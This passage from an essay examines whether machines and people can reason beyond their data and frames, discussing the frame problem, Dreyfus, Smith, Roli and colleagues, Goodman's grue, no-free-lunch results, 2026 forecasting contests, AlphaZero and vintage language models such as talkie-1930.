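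*ProRAC* (2025), a paper on combining language models with symbolic reasoning about actions, is less encouraging. It classifies the wrong answers that language models gave with and without the new method. Some errors concerned what an action leaves unchanged, which is the original frame problem. Others concerned indirect effects, like the bomb on R1's wagon, or the conditions an action needs in order to work. Developers have since released stronger models than those in either study, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The models in *ProRAC* also gave wrong answers rather than stalling as R2D1 did, and people make similar errors. A novice chess player often misses a consequence of pieces in plain view. Fodor replied to this comparison that human error doesn't explain how people limit what they consider. He was right that the explanation is still missing, but it is missing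 for people too, so its absence doesn't show that they have an ability machines lack.

A follower of Dreyfus could reply that the models got their sense of relevance from the people who wrote the text. That is probably true, but it only repeats the claim about where the models' knowledge comes from. If a system can learn much of the background by reading, it doesn't need a body for that part. The follower's reply is stronger for knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how tightly to hold a wet glass.

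Dreyfus also had to explain how people escape the regress. He wrote that familiarity with how things behave lets people "step back and figure out what is relevant", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not explain how. For a mechanism, he turned to Walter Freeman's theory of the brain, in which past experience leaves stable patterns of activity that sort possible responses. At that level of description, the theory sounds more like a trained neural network than a database of facts, which makes it an awkward basis for an argument against networks.

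In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) complained that philosophers had grouped "merely superficially related" objections under one name, and his complaint applies to Dennett's and Dreyfus's objections. Dennett's problem is about behaviour, so a robot that reliably saved its battery in unfamiliar rooms would solve it. If programming produced that behaviour, the robot would also refute Dreyfus's claim that programming cannot do so. Its success would not settle whether people rely on their bodies and upbringing to do the same thing.

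### Reckoning and judgment

Smith gives modern machine learning more credit than Dreyfus gave the programs of his day. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he divides intelligence into reckoning and judgment. A system reckons when it manipulates representations that it receives as input. Older logical programs do this by drawing long chains of inferences from a few closely connected variables, while neural networks draw short chains from a huge number of loosely connected variables.

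Smith thinks registration, his word for taking the world to consist of certain objects and properties, explains why networks succeed where logical programs failed. The world is messy and doesn't come already divided up. A radiologist may register a white patch on an X-ray as diseased tissue, while an engineer registers the same patch as a fault in the detector. Logical programs took their objects and properties from programmers as if these were given. Networks can keep detail that a list of categories leaves out, such as the density and shape of a tumour. Smith accepts that some systems, such as game-playing ones, learn to register for themselves, so his case doesn't depend on machines having no categories of their own.

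This view depends on what happens when the categories are wrong. Smith holds that there is no universal conceptual scheme, meaning no single way of dividing up the world that serves every purpose. How people register things depends partly on their interests, culture and projects, so a scheme that suits one purpose may omit what matters for another. No finite description can include everything that might turn out to matter. Smith imagines a child who lets a catastrophe happen and protests, "But I did everything you said!" No instructions could have covered every catastrophe, which is why people leave children with adults who have judgment.

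Judgment requires holding a scheme accountable to the world, which Smith illustrates with a cup of coffee. If the cup seemed to jump two inches into the air by itself, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had knocked the desk, or that there had been an earthquake. He treats the impossible appearance as evidence of a mistake, which he then tries to find. The mistake is usually in the observation, but sometimes it is in the scheme, and he has to replace it.

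The hospital program from 2019 illustrates both cases. If a scan appeared to show the heart on the right side of the chest, a radiologist would question the observation, first checking whether someone had flipped the image. If patients labelled "pneumonia" kept failing to respond to the usual drugs and tested negative for every known germ, it would be sensible to suspect that the list of diseases was incomplete. The program can do neither, because it only turns scans into probabilities for three labels.

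However, much of this checking seems to require only reckoning. A system with access to treatment records could compare what its labels predict with what happens to patients, notice that one label predicts badly, and propose splitting it. Smith says that judgment requires being oriented towards the world and not just towards representations of it. But in his own example, he too works from sensory input. He avoids error by comparing that input with everything else he knows about cups and desks, and then looking again. A machine could do this to some degree if it had enough knowledge and a way to take another measurement.

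Smith could answer that the comparison with treatment records is part of a scheme the designers chose, and that a system with judgment would have to be able to question that scheme and any other that might apply. The hospital system would indeed lack that ability. Still, people don't question all of their assumptions either, and Smith describes judgment as something humans have "at their best". He denies that more data, faster processors and better algorithms will give machines judgment, but he gives no argument in the essay that systems must still lack it as they acquire more ways to check themselves.

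Krzanowski and Polak (2022), in *Ontology and AI Paradigms*, take up Smith's distinction and reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their example, a self-driving car treats a pedestrian as an obstacle to avoid, whereas a human driver sees a person. They regard this gap as a technical failure that engineers could eventually repair. The example mixes two differences. The first affects driving, because a person may wave a car on or step back to the kerb, and a car that registers only obstacles will predict such actions badly. Engineers can address this by adding people to the car's categories. The second is that hitting someone would trouble a human driver but not the car, and better categories would not change that.

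### What an engine block is for

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, attribute the limit on machines to the nature of algorithms. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to someone with a goal, such as a step that can be climbed or a locked door that prevents entry. They argue that finding new affordances is essential to general intelligence and that no algorithm can do it.

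Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. Its makers designed it to power a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down paper, or crack coconuts with one of its corners. Roli and colleagues say that nobody can list all its uses in advance. They say the uses depend on people's goals and circumstances, which keep changing, but they don't claim that the number of uses is infinite. One use also doesn't follow from another. Somebody who uses the block as a paperweight cares about its weight and can ignore its corners, which matter for cracking coconuts.

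They then consider a planning program that knows only that the block is heavy and that heavy things hold down paper. It can deduce that the block will work as a paperweight. To find the coconut use, it would also need the following:

$$\text{HardCorners}(\text{block}), \qquad \text{Breakable}(\text{coconut})$$

$$\text{HardCorners}(x) \wedge \text{Breakable}(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{hitting } y \text{ on } x \text{ breaks } y$$

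If a programmer supplies these lines, the program finds the use. If not, no amount of reasoning about paperweights will produce it. Switching to probabilities doesn't help either. A program that updates its beliefs about a hypothesis $h$ on evidence $e$ uses the rule

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

and a hypothesis that isn't in the program has no $P(h)$ to update. Roli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can only combine elements already in its ontology, as a child combines Lego bricks. A person can bring sticky tape and a knife, and make joints and shapes that the bricks were not designed for.

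But the added lines give just two properties and one general rule, with no mention of using an engine block to crack a coconut. With 50 hard-cornered objects and 40 breakable ones, the rule yields 2,000 pairings, most of which no programmer would have thought about. Roli and colleagues reply that a use doesn't count as a discovery if it follows from what the programmer put in. By that standard, a person who already knew that hard corners break brittle things would discover nothing on first cracking a coconut against an engine. So the impossibility of listing all uses doesn't by itself stop a program from finding new ones. Similarly, nobody can list the sentences people will type next year, but language models will still respond to them.

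The argument is much stronger when the program's description leaves out the property itself. A program that describes the block only by its weight and price can't infer that the block has corners. The hospital program has this limitation, and according to Roli and colleagues, so do simulations of evolution. In Avida, a simulated world of digital organisms, nothing enters from outside what the designers defined. The organisms can start to feed on a "new" nutrient only because the designers had given it the property of being food.

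Deep learning is the obvious counterexample, because nobody gives a neural network a list of properties. Roli and colleagues accept that the network's ontology isn't explicit, but they say that the algorithm, the training setup and the designers' measure of success still fix it implicitly. This greatly weakens their claim, because an implicit limit, like Felin and Holweg's limit to combinations of known words, might not exclude anything that people can put into words. A person's brain and senses also set implicit limits. The important question is again whether a language model can pick out the useful combinations. Its answers about engine blocks don't test this, because the coconut example has been in print since 2022. Experiments on the concepts that networks learn are better evidence.

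Roli and colleagues also discuss a robot that has to open coconuts with only the engine block available. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect something hard and sharp. But it wouldn't know that this property matters and the block's shift to the left doesn't, and it would have no way to tell that it was getting closer. This is a real difficulty for blind search. If success takes ten particular moves in order, and the robot chooses each from ten options, it will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. But a robot with some knowledge of how things break could work backwards from an open coconut to a cracked shell, and then to something hard enough to crack it.

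Roli and colleagues attribute human discovery to insight, which they assert is not algorithmic. They quote the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared doing mathematics to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. Wiles was describing how the search felt, not what his brain was doing, so his account can't settle whether an algorithm could do the same.

Their treatment of abduction has a similar gap. They define it as explaining an observation by an already known condition, like a dead battery in a car that won't start, and infer that it cannot reveal anything outside the ontology. But the doctors in Wuhan inferred from strange scans that there was a virus nobody had catalogued. If "a new virus" was already inside their ontology because they had the category of viruses, then a reasoner can make important discoveries without leaving an ontology. If it was outside, then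 abduction can take a reasoner beyond one.

### Having something to lose

Roli and colleagues argue that machines have this limitation because "algorithms cannot want anything". A living thing continually produces and repairs its own parts, and it dies if it stops. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, which gives it goals, and those goals make certain features of its surroundings count as opportunities. A program has no such needs. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Smith similarly holds that a system with judgment must be vulnerable to real threats and must, in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, "give a damn".

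Roli and colleagues wrote in their 2022 article that an AI system's actions do not come from the "historicity of internal organization". In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that a language model has gigabytes of that in its weights, and that the phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory". This is a good answer to that line but not to the whole argument, which is about self-maintenance. Although a model's weights are a product of its past, the model doesn't keep its own hardware running.

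Roli and colleagues don't show that a system has to maintain itself in order to find a new use for something. A cook with no interest in coconuts can work out how to open one for a customer, and a program might do the same with a goal that its user supplies. They consider the possibility that nobody could tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observation, and concede that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that their account of living things explains more than its rivals, but they name no task at which the algorithm would fail. Yet they also conclude that organisms can behave in ways no algorithm could reproduce, which needs behavioural evidence.

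Other arguments about stakes don't lead to a prediction of this kind. In *The Ontological Barrier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yacobi (2025) argues that AI cannot grasp mortality because it doesn't live or die, though he allows that it may surpass human intelligence in some areas. He concludes that AI should not replace people in roles that call for ethical or judicial judgment. Someone could accept this conclusion and still expect a machine to find a missing disease.

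Having a stake in the outcome may matter more for whether anyone looks for faults in the frame. A doctor whose patients keep dying has a reason to doubt the list of diseases, but the hospital program does not, because its training rewarded it only for matching radiologists' labels. Its designers could reward it for patients' survival instead, and a system that searched widely for ways to improve survival might find that the list was the problem. The designers would still have chosen the goal, and they would have to decide how to count a patient who lives longer but in pain.

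## The view that every reasoner has these limits and can widen them

A third view holds that people and machines alike can get beyond their experience only by using assumptions that experience cannot prove, and that both reason inside frames they cannot fully check. It differs from the views of Felin, Dreyfus, Smith, and Roli and colleagues, who all credit people with something that machines lack, such as beliefs that run ahead of the evidence or a stake in what happens. On this third view, both people and machines can widen their limits by adopting better assumptions, listening to others or trying things out. The case for the limits comes from philosophy and a short piece of mathematics. Whether people widen their limits further than machines do is an empirical question, and the evidence from forecasting changed a good deal during 2026.

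### Bread and emeralds

Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect that bread, which has nourished people until now, will nourish them tomorrow. Logic doesn't, because bread could stop nourishing people without contradiction. Nature has been regular so far, but treating that as a reason to expect regularity tomorrow is circular, because it relies on the same kind of inference that needs support. Hume concluded that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit. He thought animals learned in the same way.

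In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that someone who grants that the future will resemble the past still has to say in which respects. He invented the word "grue". With 2030 as the date, its definition is:

$$x \text{ is grue} \iff \begin{cases} x \text{ is green}, & \text{if someone first examines it before 2030}\\ x \text{ is blue}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses disagree about any emerald first examined in 2030 or later. One objection is that "grue" is a trick word because its definition contains a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" is defined like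 "grue", but with the colors swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, and could raise the same objection to "green".

Goodman's answer was that people generalise with "green" because they have a long record of doing so. That describes a practice without proving that it will keep working. The lesson for the framing claim is that observations don't determine the categories a reasoner uses to generalise from them, so doctors also had to bring their categories to the evidence.

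### Six patients out of eight

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell applied this reasoning to programs in 1980. He argued that a program without an inductive bias could never classify a case it had not seen.

A small example shows why. Suppose a clinic records whether each patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, and a learner has to work out the rule by which a doctor refers patients to a specialist. Three yes-or-no features give $2^3 = 8$ kinds of patient. The doctor may refer or not refer each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The learner sees the doctor's decision for six kinds. It has not seen a patient with only a fever, or a patient with a cough and a shadow but no fever. Four rules still fit everything it has seen:

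| Rule still possible | Fever only | Cough and shadow, no fever | Correct answers if the learner refers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refer | refer | 2 |
| B | refer | don't refer | 1 |
| C | don't refer | refer | 1 |
| D | don't refer | don't refer | 0 |

The learner gets one of the two patients right on average across the four rules. Any other pair of guesses has the same average, so a careful statistical method does no better than a coin flip. In 1996 David Wolpert proved more generally that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning algorithm makes the same share of errors on cases outside its training data. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems.

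The theorem assumes that all rules are equally likely. In the clinic, this would mean that the doctor tosses a separate coin for each kind of patient, so six decisions carry no information about the other two. Nothing could learn in such a world, because it has no regularities. The result doesn't apply to real learning because some rules are far more common than others, and a learner does well if its inductive bias favours the common ones.

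Suppose the doctor considers only one feature, or treats everybody alike. That leaves eight possible rules, and any two of them disagree about at least four kinds of patient. Six decisions are therefore always enough to identify the doctor's rule. A learner that assumes the doctor decides in one of these ways can go beyond its data and get both remaining patients right, because its assumption is true.

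Now suppose the doctor really refers anyone with at least two of the three signs. For the six kinds of patient in the records, this rule gives the same decisions as "refer anyone with a fever", so the learner can't tell from the records which rule the doctor uses. It settles on the fever rule, then wrongly refers the patient with only a fever and wrongly sends home the patient with a cough and a shadow.

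A person with the same records and the same assumption would make the same mistakes, so these results can't support the view that machines in particular never get beyond their data. People could still have better biases than machines. They get many of their biases from evolution and upbringing, while a language model gets its biases from its architecture and the text it has already been trained on. Felin and Holweg point out that children learn to speak from far fewer words than a model needs. This may be evidence that people have better biases for language, since a learner whose bias suits language should need fewer words to learn it.

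### Checking a frame from inside

Fauriat extends the argument from rules to frames. Before anyone can predict something, they have to decide which variables to consider. That decision depends on their idea of what could matter, which comes from their frame, the way they already see the problem. They can test how well their model predicts with the variables it has, but to notice a missing variable they would need a category that the model lacks. In his view, a formal procedure for checking frames doesn't help, because somebody has to specify what it checks, and that specification is another frame. Deduction doesn't help either, because it starts from axioms that somebody chose.

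Fauriat says that Anthropic's language model Claude wrote his article's prose under his direction, and that he had already set out the article's perspective in a 2022 book. He acknowledges the irony of using such a model to warn against automated reasoning. The argument's origin doesn't make it better or worse, but it needs checking like any other.

His main illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. A simple way to turn such a record into a prediction is Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of another feeding after $n$ feedings in a row:

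$$P(\text{fed tomorrow}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

On the day before the holiday, after 300 mornings, the turkey would be 99.7 per cent sure of breakfast. Fauriat says that the turkey's statistics are sound and that the surprise comes from something it had no category for.

That diagnosis seems only partly right. "Fed every morning until the holiday, and not after" refers only to feedings and dates, so a turkey could state it without any new category. It is a grue-like hypothesis, and it fits the 300 mornings as well as "fed every morning" does. The turkey had no reason to take it seriously, but would have had one if it had known what happened to last year's turkeys.

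Fauriat accepts that new considerations can reach a reasoner, either because somebody with a different view points them out or because the reasoner runs into them while exploring. Neither way is guaranteed to work, and exploration can be too dangerous to attempt. This is still a large concession, because it means that a frame nobody can check from inside may be quite easy to correct from outside.

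One of his own examples supports the concession. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather, and Fauriat writes that the engineering analysis gave temperature too little prominence. But the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters saw the danger from the cold and argued against launching. Their managers overruled them.

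A reasoner can also learn from failed predictions, without outside help, that its frame is bad, as when the usual pneumonia drugs keep failing. These failures don't show what the frame is missing, and in the turkey's case they come too late. So Fauriat is right that no method can certify a frame, but a reasoner can sometimes tell that its frame is faulty.

### Expert intuition and business plans

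People's judgment also depends on what they have practised. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Fire commanders often meet both conditions. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, though they may feel just as confident.

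In machine learning terms, expert intuition works inside the training distribution, and experts get little warning when they leave it. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people can also use other methods. The doctors in Wuhan had no practice with the new virus, but they could still send samples for sequencing.

Business strategy should be hard for everyone, because its regularity is doubtful and feedback is slow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) compared business plans written by entrepreneurs with plans written by GPT-3.5, a comparison Csaszar later cited in the strategy debate. They took ten plans from applicants to a European start-up accelerator, which had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investment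 experience rated the plans without being told who had written which. The model's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. They scored higher than the rejected applicants' plans and about the same as the accepted applicants' plans.

In their other study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average scores of the investors who judged them. This shows only that they tended to agree, and the model and the investors could easily share the same mistakes. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. But it still matters that the entrepreneurs had chosen every problem, which is the step Sako says people must take.

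In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested language models' predictions against real outcomes. In the autumn of 2025 they chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training had ended. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. The researchers deposited the predictions before the results came in.

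Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a correlation of 0.74 between its ranking and the final one. The best investor reached 0.45, the managers' combined ranking 0.19, and the weakest investor 0.04, where guessing would give 0. The sample was only thirty projects, and the gap between the best model and the best investor falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The results also depend on the measure used. The managers' top five picks raised 85 per cent as much as the real top five, while the best investor's raised 50 per cent. Eleven models also passed 83 per cent, so on the measure closest to an investor's interests, ordinary managers as a group did about as well as good models.

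No model could have remembered how these projects turned out, so the better models did reach beyond their data. But a new gadget on Kickstarter is a very familiar kind of case. Another model, GPT-5, had also condensed each campaign page into a standard summary under headings such as the product's features, team and risks, so nobody in the study had to decide what was relevant. Csaszar and colleagues say the result does not refute Felin and Holweg, because the task may not require building a new theory.

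### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of events, from elections to data-centre regulations. Professionals used to win them. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals scored higher in all four, and chance might plausibly explain the margin in only one. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professionals ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

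Within months, in July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, and it asks only about events that have not yet happened. On 5 September AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

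The claim of parity should be partly discounted. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving models are being compared with a fixed record. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but this is a real weakness in the comparison. Earlier in the year, it pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions with known answers were mostly short-range, which may favour whoever reads the news fastest.

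On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested as of 11 August had done worse than the price and that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. Copying the price would have matched the best of them. On these questions, neither people nor machines have shown that they can add much to the information already in the price.

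The Metaculus Cup is also weaker evidence than it looks. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and points out that top human forecasters already use AI for research. Its author thinks language models have worse judgment than people because they lack the feel for events that comes from living, which is close to Dreyfus's view. But he now thinks judgment matters less than he had believed, because forecasters often rely on it when proper analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files.

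AI systems can also practise on past events in a way that people can't, because a person who knows the result can't forget it. A company can give its system only the information available before the event, score the forecast, change the instructions and run it again. This gives the system much of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein's experts needed years to collect. A known flaw is that later information tends to leak into the old material, and *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of parity that depend on this method.

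It is less clear how far this skill extends to other kinds of question. A conditional forecast concerns what will happen if something else does, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them. Researchers in the field think the systems have improved but still trail the best superforecasters. Decision-makers usually want to know what an action would cause, which is harder still and belongs to the second rung of Pearl's ladder. Tournaments also set the questions in advance, so they reward forecasters for good probabilities but not for recognizing that the questions are about the wrong thing.

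### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that machines should explore more, which would help them if exploration is one way out of a frame. David Silver led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects their essay with Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that the largest advances in AI come from machines that improve themselves with massive computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

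Silver and Sutton agree with much of what Felin and Holweg say. They think a system that imitates people will not surpass them in important fields, and that human raters make this worse because they will not reward a strategy whose merits they can't see. They have their own version of the 1633 thought experiment, in which a system trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago explains physical events in terms of gods. But people abandoned such explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton, unlike Felin and Holweg, expect machines to do the same if they can act, observe the results and learn over months or years.

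Their recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more, using feedback from a proof checker on which steps were valid. Their older example is AlphaZero, which started with no human examples at all.

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, a way of representing the board and the moves, and the result of each finished game. They gave it no human games, no list of openings and no values for the pieces. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of the final result, from $-1$ for a loss to $1$ for a win. At the start these outputs are useless. Before each move, AlphaZero uses the rules to look ahead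 along many lines of play, concentrating on those that the network rates highly. This search produces better move probabilities, $\pi_a$. AlphaZero chooses a move from them, plays both sides to the end of the game, and records the result $z$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Reducing $(z - v)^2$ brings the network's estimates closer to the results of real games. Reducing the negated sum brings the move it would choose without looking ahead closer to the one it chose after looking ahead. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

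After training for nine hours over about 44 million games, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155 and losing 6. During training it had rediscovered openings that people had developed over centuries. It also surprised experts by giving up pieces for long-term pressure and pushing the pawns at the edge of the board towards the enemy king. Silver and Sutton write that its new strategies changed how people play, and researchers have since searched its network for ideas that grandmasters could learn.

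AlphaZero refutes the reach claim in its usual form, since it learned from games it had played against itself, and no archive of human play limited what it could find. The result of each game also gave it a signal about which moves mattered. The program that prints every theorem of arithmetic has no such signal about its theorems.

People defined AlphaZero's board, pieces, rules and goal, and the program could not revise them, just as the hospital program could not revise its list of diseases. Defenders of the framing claim will raise this as an objection, but chess masters also work within fixed rules while they play, and they still make discoveries. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, matched AlphaZero at chess without using the rules in its search, because it learned from play to predict what its moves would lead to. This narrows the objection, but people still chose the game, gave MuZero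 the legal moves in the position on the board, and decided what counted as winning.

The objection is stronger outside games. The rules of chess are complete, so AlphaZero could never learn anything false about chess by playing against itself, but no such rules exist for a hospital. If designers built a simulated hospital using only the diseases known in 2019, a program could treat millions of simulated patients and never encounter COVID-19. Roli and colleagues raised the same objection to simulated evolution. Silver and Sutton concede that AlphaZero and similar programs handled only closed problems with precisely defined rewards, not open-ended ones.

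Silver and Sutton's remedy is to let systems learn from the world instead of a simulation. This answers part of the objection, because real patients can have diseases that no designer thought of. It also makes learning slower and more dangerous. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but a medical system can't try treatments at random. Silver and Sutton accept that a new drug would still have to go through trials in real time.

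Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a separate network could turn it into a reward based on measurements like resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. But heart rate is only a proxy for fitness. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, lower resting heart rate without making anybody fitter, so a system that optimized hard enough for a low heart rate might recommend one. Silver and Sutton answer that the user would report being dissatisfied, and the reward would change in response. That could work well for fitness, where users soon notice that they still get out of breath on the stairs. It would work much less well where the harm takes years to appear or falls on people who aren't asked for feedback.

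## Tests in which the training data are known

AlphaZero's designers knew exactly what it had learned from. Hardly anyone outside the company that built a large language model knows what that model was trained on, because developers rarely publish the training text, which can run to trillions of words. This makes most tests of the reach claim inconclusive. When a model solves a problem, the solution may have been in its training text, and when it fails, a critic can call the problem out of distribution but can't check.

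Researchers often get around this by testing a model on material that appeared after its training ended, as the Kickstarter study did. *InquiTree* (2026), which tested AI agents on research problems drawn from 30 scientific papers, found that every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers from after its stated cutoff date. It concludes that competence on standard tests may often be "an illusion of discovery". That may explain the drop, but the later papers may also have been harder, and a stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model has read. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that the stated and effective cutoffs of modern language models differ.

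Researchers can remove much of this doubt by choosing the training data themselves. Some train small networks on examples they have generated. Others train language models only on text from before a certain date, then ask them about things nobody knew at the time.

### Functions and letter strings

In November 2023 Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni of Google DeepMind published *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on numbers instead of words. Each training sequence listed inputs to a hidden function $f$ along with its outputs, and the network had to predict the next output:

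$$x_1,\ f(x_1),\ x_2,\ f(x_2),\ \ldots,\ x_n,\ ?$$

The functions came from a few families, including straight-line (linear) functions, linear functions that ignore most of their inputs, and sine waves. When the training data mixed two families, the network could identify the family from the examples in a new sequence and predict almost as accurately as a network trained on that family alone. The specific functions in the test were not in its training data, so it went beyond that data in a limited way.

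The network did badly when the researchers blended two families. With $g$ a linear function, $h$ a sine wave and $w$ a number between 0 and 1, the blend is

$$f(x) = w\,g(x) + (1-w)\,h(x)$$

When $w$ was close to 0 or 1, the blend was nearly a member of one family and the predictions were reasonable. At values in between, the predictions were poor, although the training data contained many examples of both families. The network also failed on sine waves much faster or slower than those in its training data.

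A perfect statistician who had been told that every function is either linear or a sine wave would give a blend a probability of zero, and so would never predict one. The training data gave the network the same information, so this result does not prove, as some commentators claimed, that transformers can't generalise beyond their data. A person shown the blend might well think of adding a trend to a cycle, but most people have seen such sums before, for instance in shop sales that grow every year and peak every December.

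Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University ran a similar experiment on step-by-step reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their 2025 paper is called *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the other moves every letter along by a fixed number of positions. Replacing each letter with the one 13 places on and then moving everything one position to the left gives

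$$\text{ABCD} \;\rightarrow\; \text{NOPQ} \;\rightarrow\; \text{OPQN}$$

The models had to write both the middle string and the final one. They got everything right on the kinds of task in their training. The researchers then trained models without one of the four ways of applying two operations in a row and tested them on it. Accuracy fell to 0.01 per cent, even though the training data included each operation in other pairings. Models trained on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter strings right, and they tended to pad or cut their answers to four letters. Extra symbols in the prompt also lowered accuracy.

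The written steps weren't a reliable guide to how a model had reached its answer. Replacing letters and moving them give the same result in either order, so a model could write the steps in the wrong order and still finish with the right string. Zhao and colleagues also found that a small amount of further training on a new kind of task restored accuracy. They concluded that the models had reproduced patterns from their training distribution rather than learning a general method.

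The obvious objection to both studies is that their models were small. The DeepMind transformer had about 9.5 million parameters (adjustable weights), and Zhao and colleagues' standard model had fewer than 100,000, though they also tried models with hundreds of millions. Modern language models are thousands of times larger than the DeepMind network. But the narrow range of the training data probably matters more. As with the clinic's referral records, a wrong rule can fit every training example. A model trained only on four-letter strings could learn the rule "always write four letters", and no example in its data would contradict it.

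A large language model is trained on a much wider range of string lengths and operations, so it should have fewer such gaps. It may still have some, and they are hard to find in a training set as large as the web. The two studies therefore show that a model with no general method can produce fluent steps and accurate answers, but not how often this happens in larger models.

### A language model that stops at 1930

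A vintage language model, which is trained only on text from before a cutoff date, offers a richer test because it learns ordinary language and a great deal about the world. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the best-known example, talkie-1930. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

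The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reproduces some of talkie's answers. Asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It added that a spark might still set Europe alight and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Asked about 2026, it described a Europe full of railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days by 1930, so the forecast was out of date even then, perhaps because much of talkie's training text was older. Nobody graded these sample answers, and plenty of people in 1930 would also have predicted no second war.

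Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising later events were to the model. Surprise here is a statistic based on the probability $P$ that a model gives to a piece of text:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of $2^{-120}$, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues calculated this measure for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in several vintage models on a different list of events, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model whose training data probably covered all of those events.

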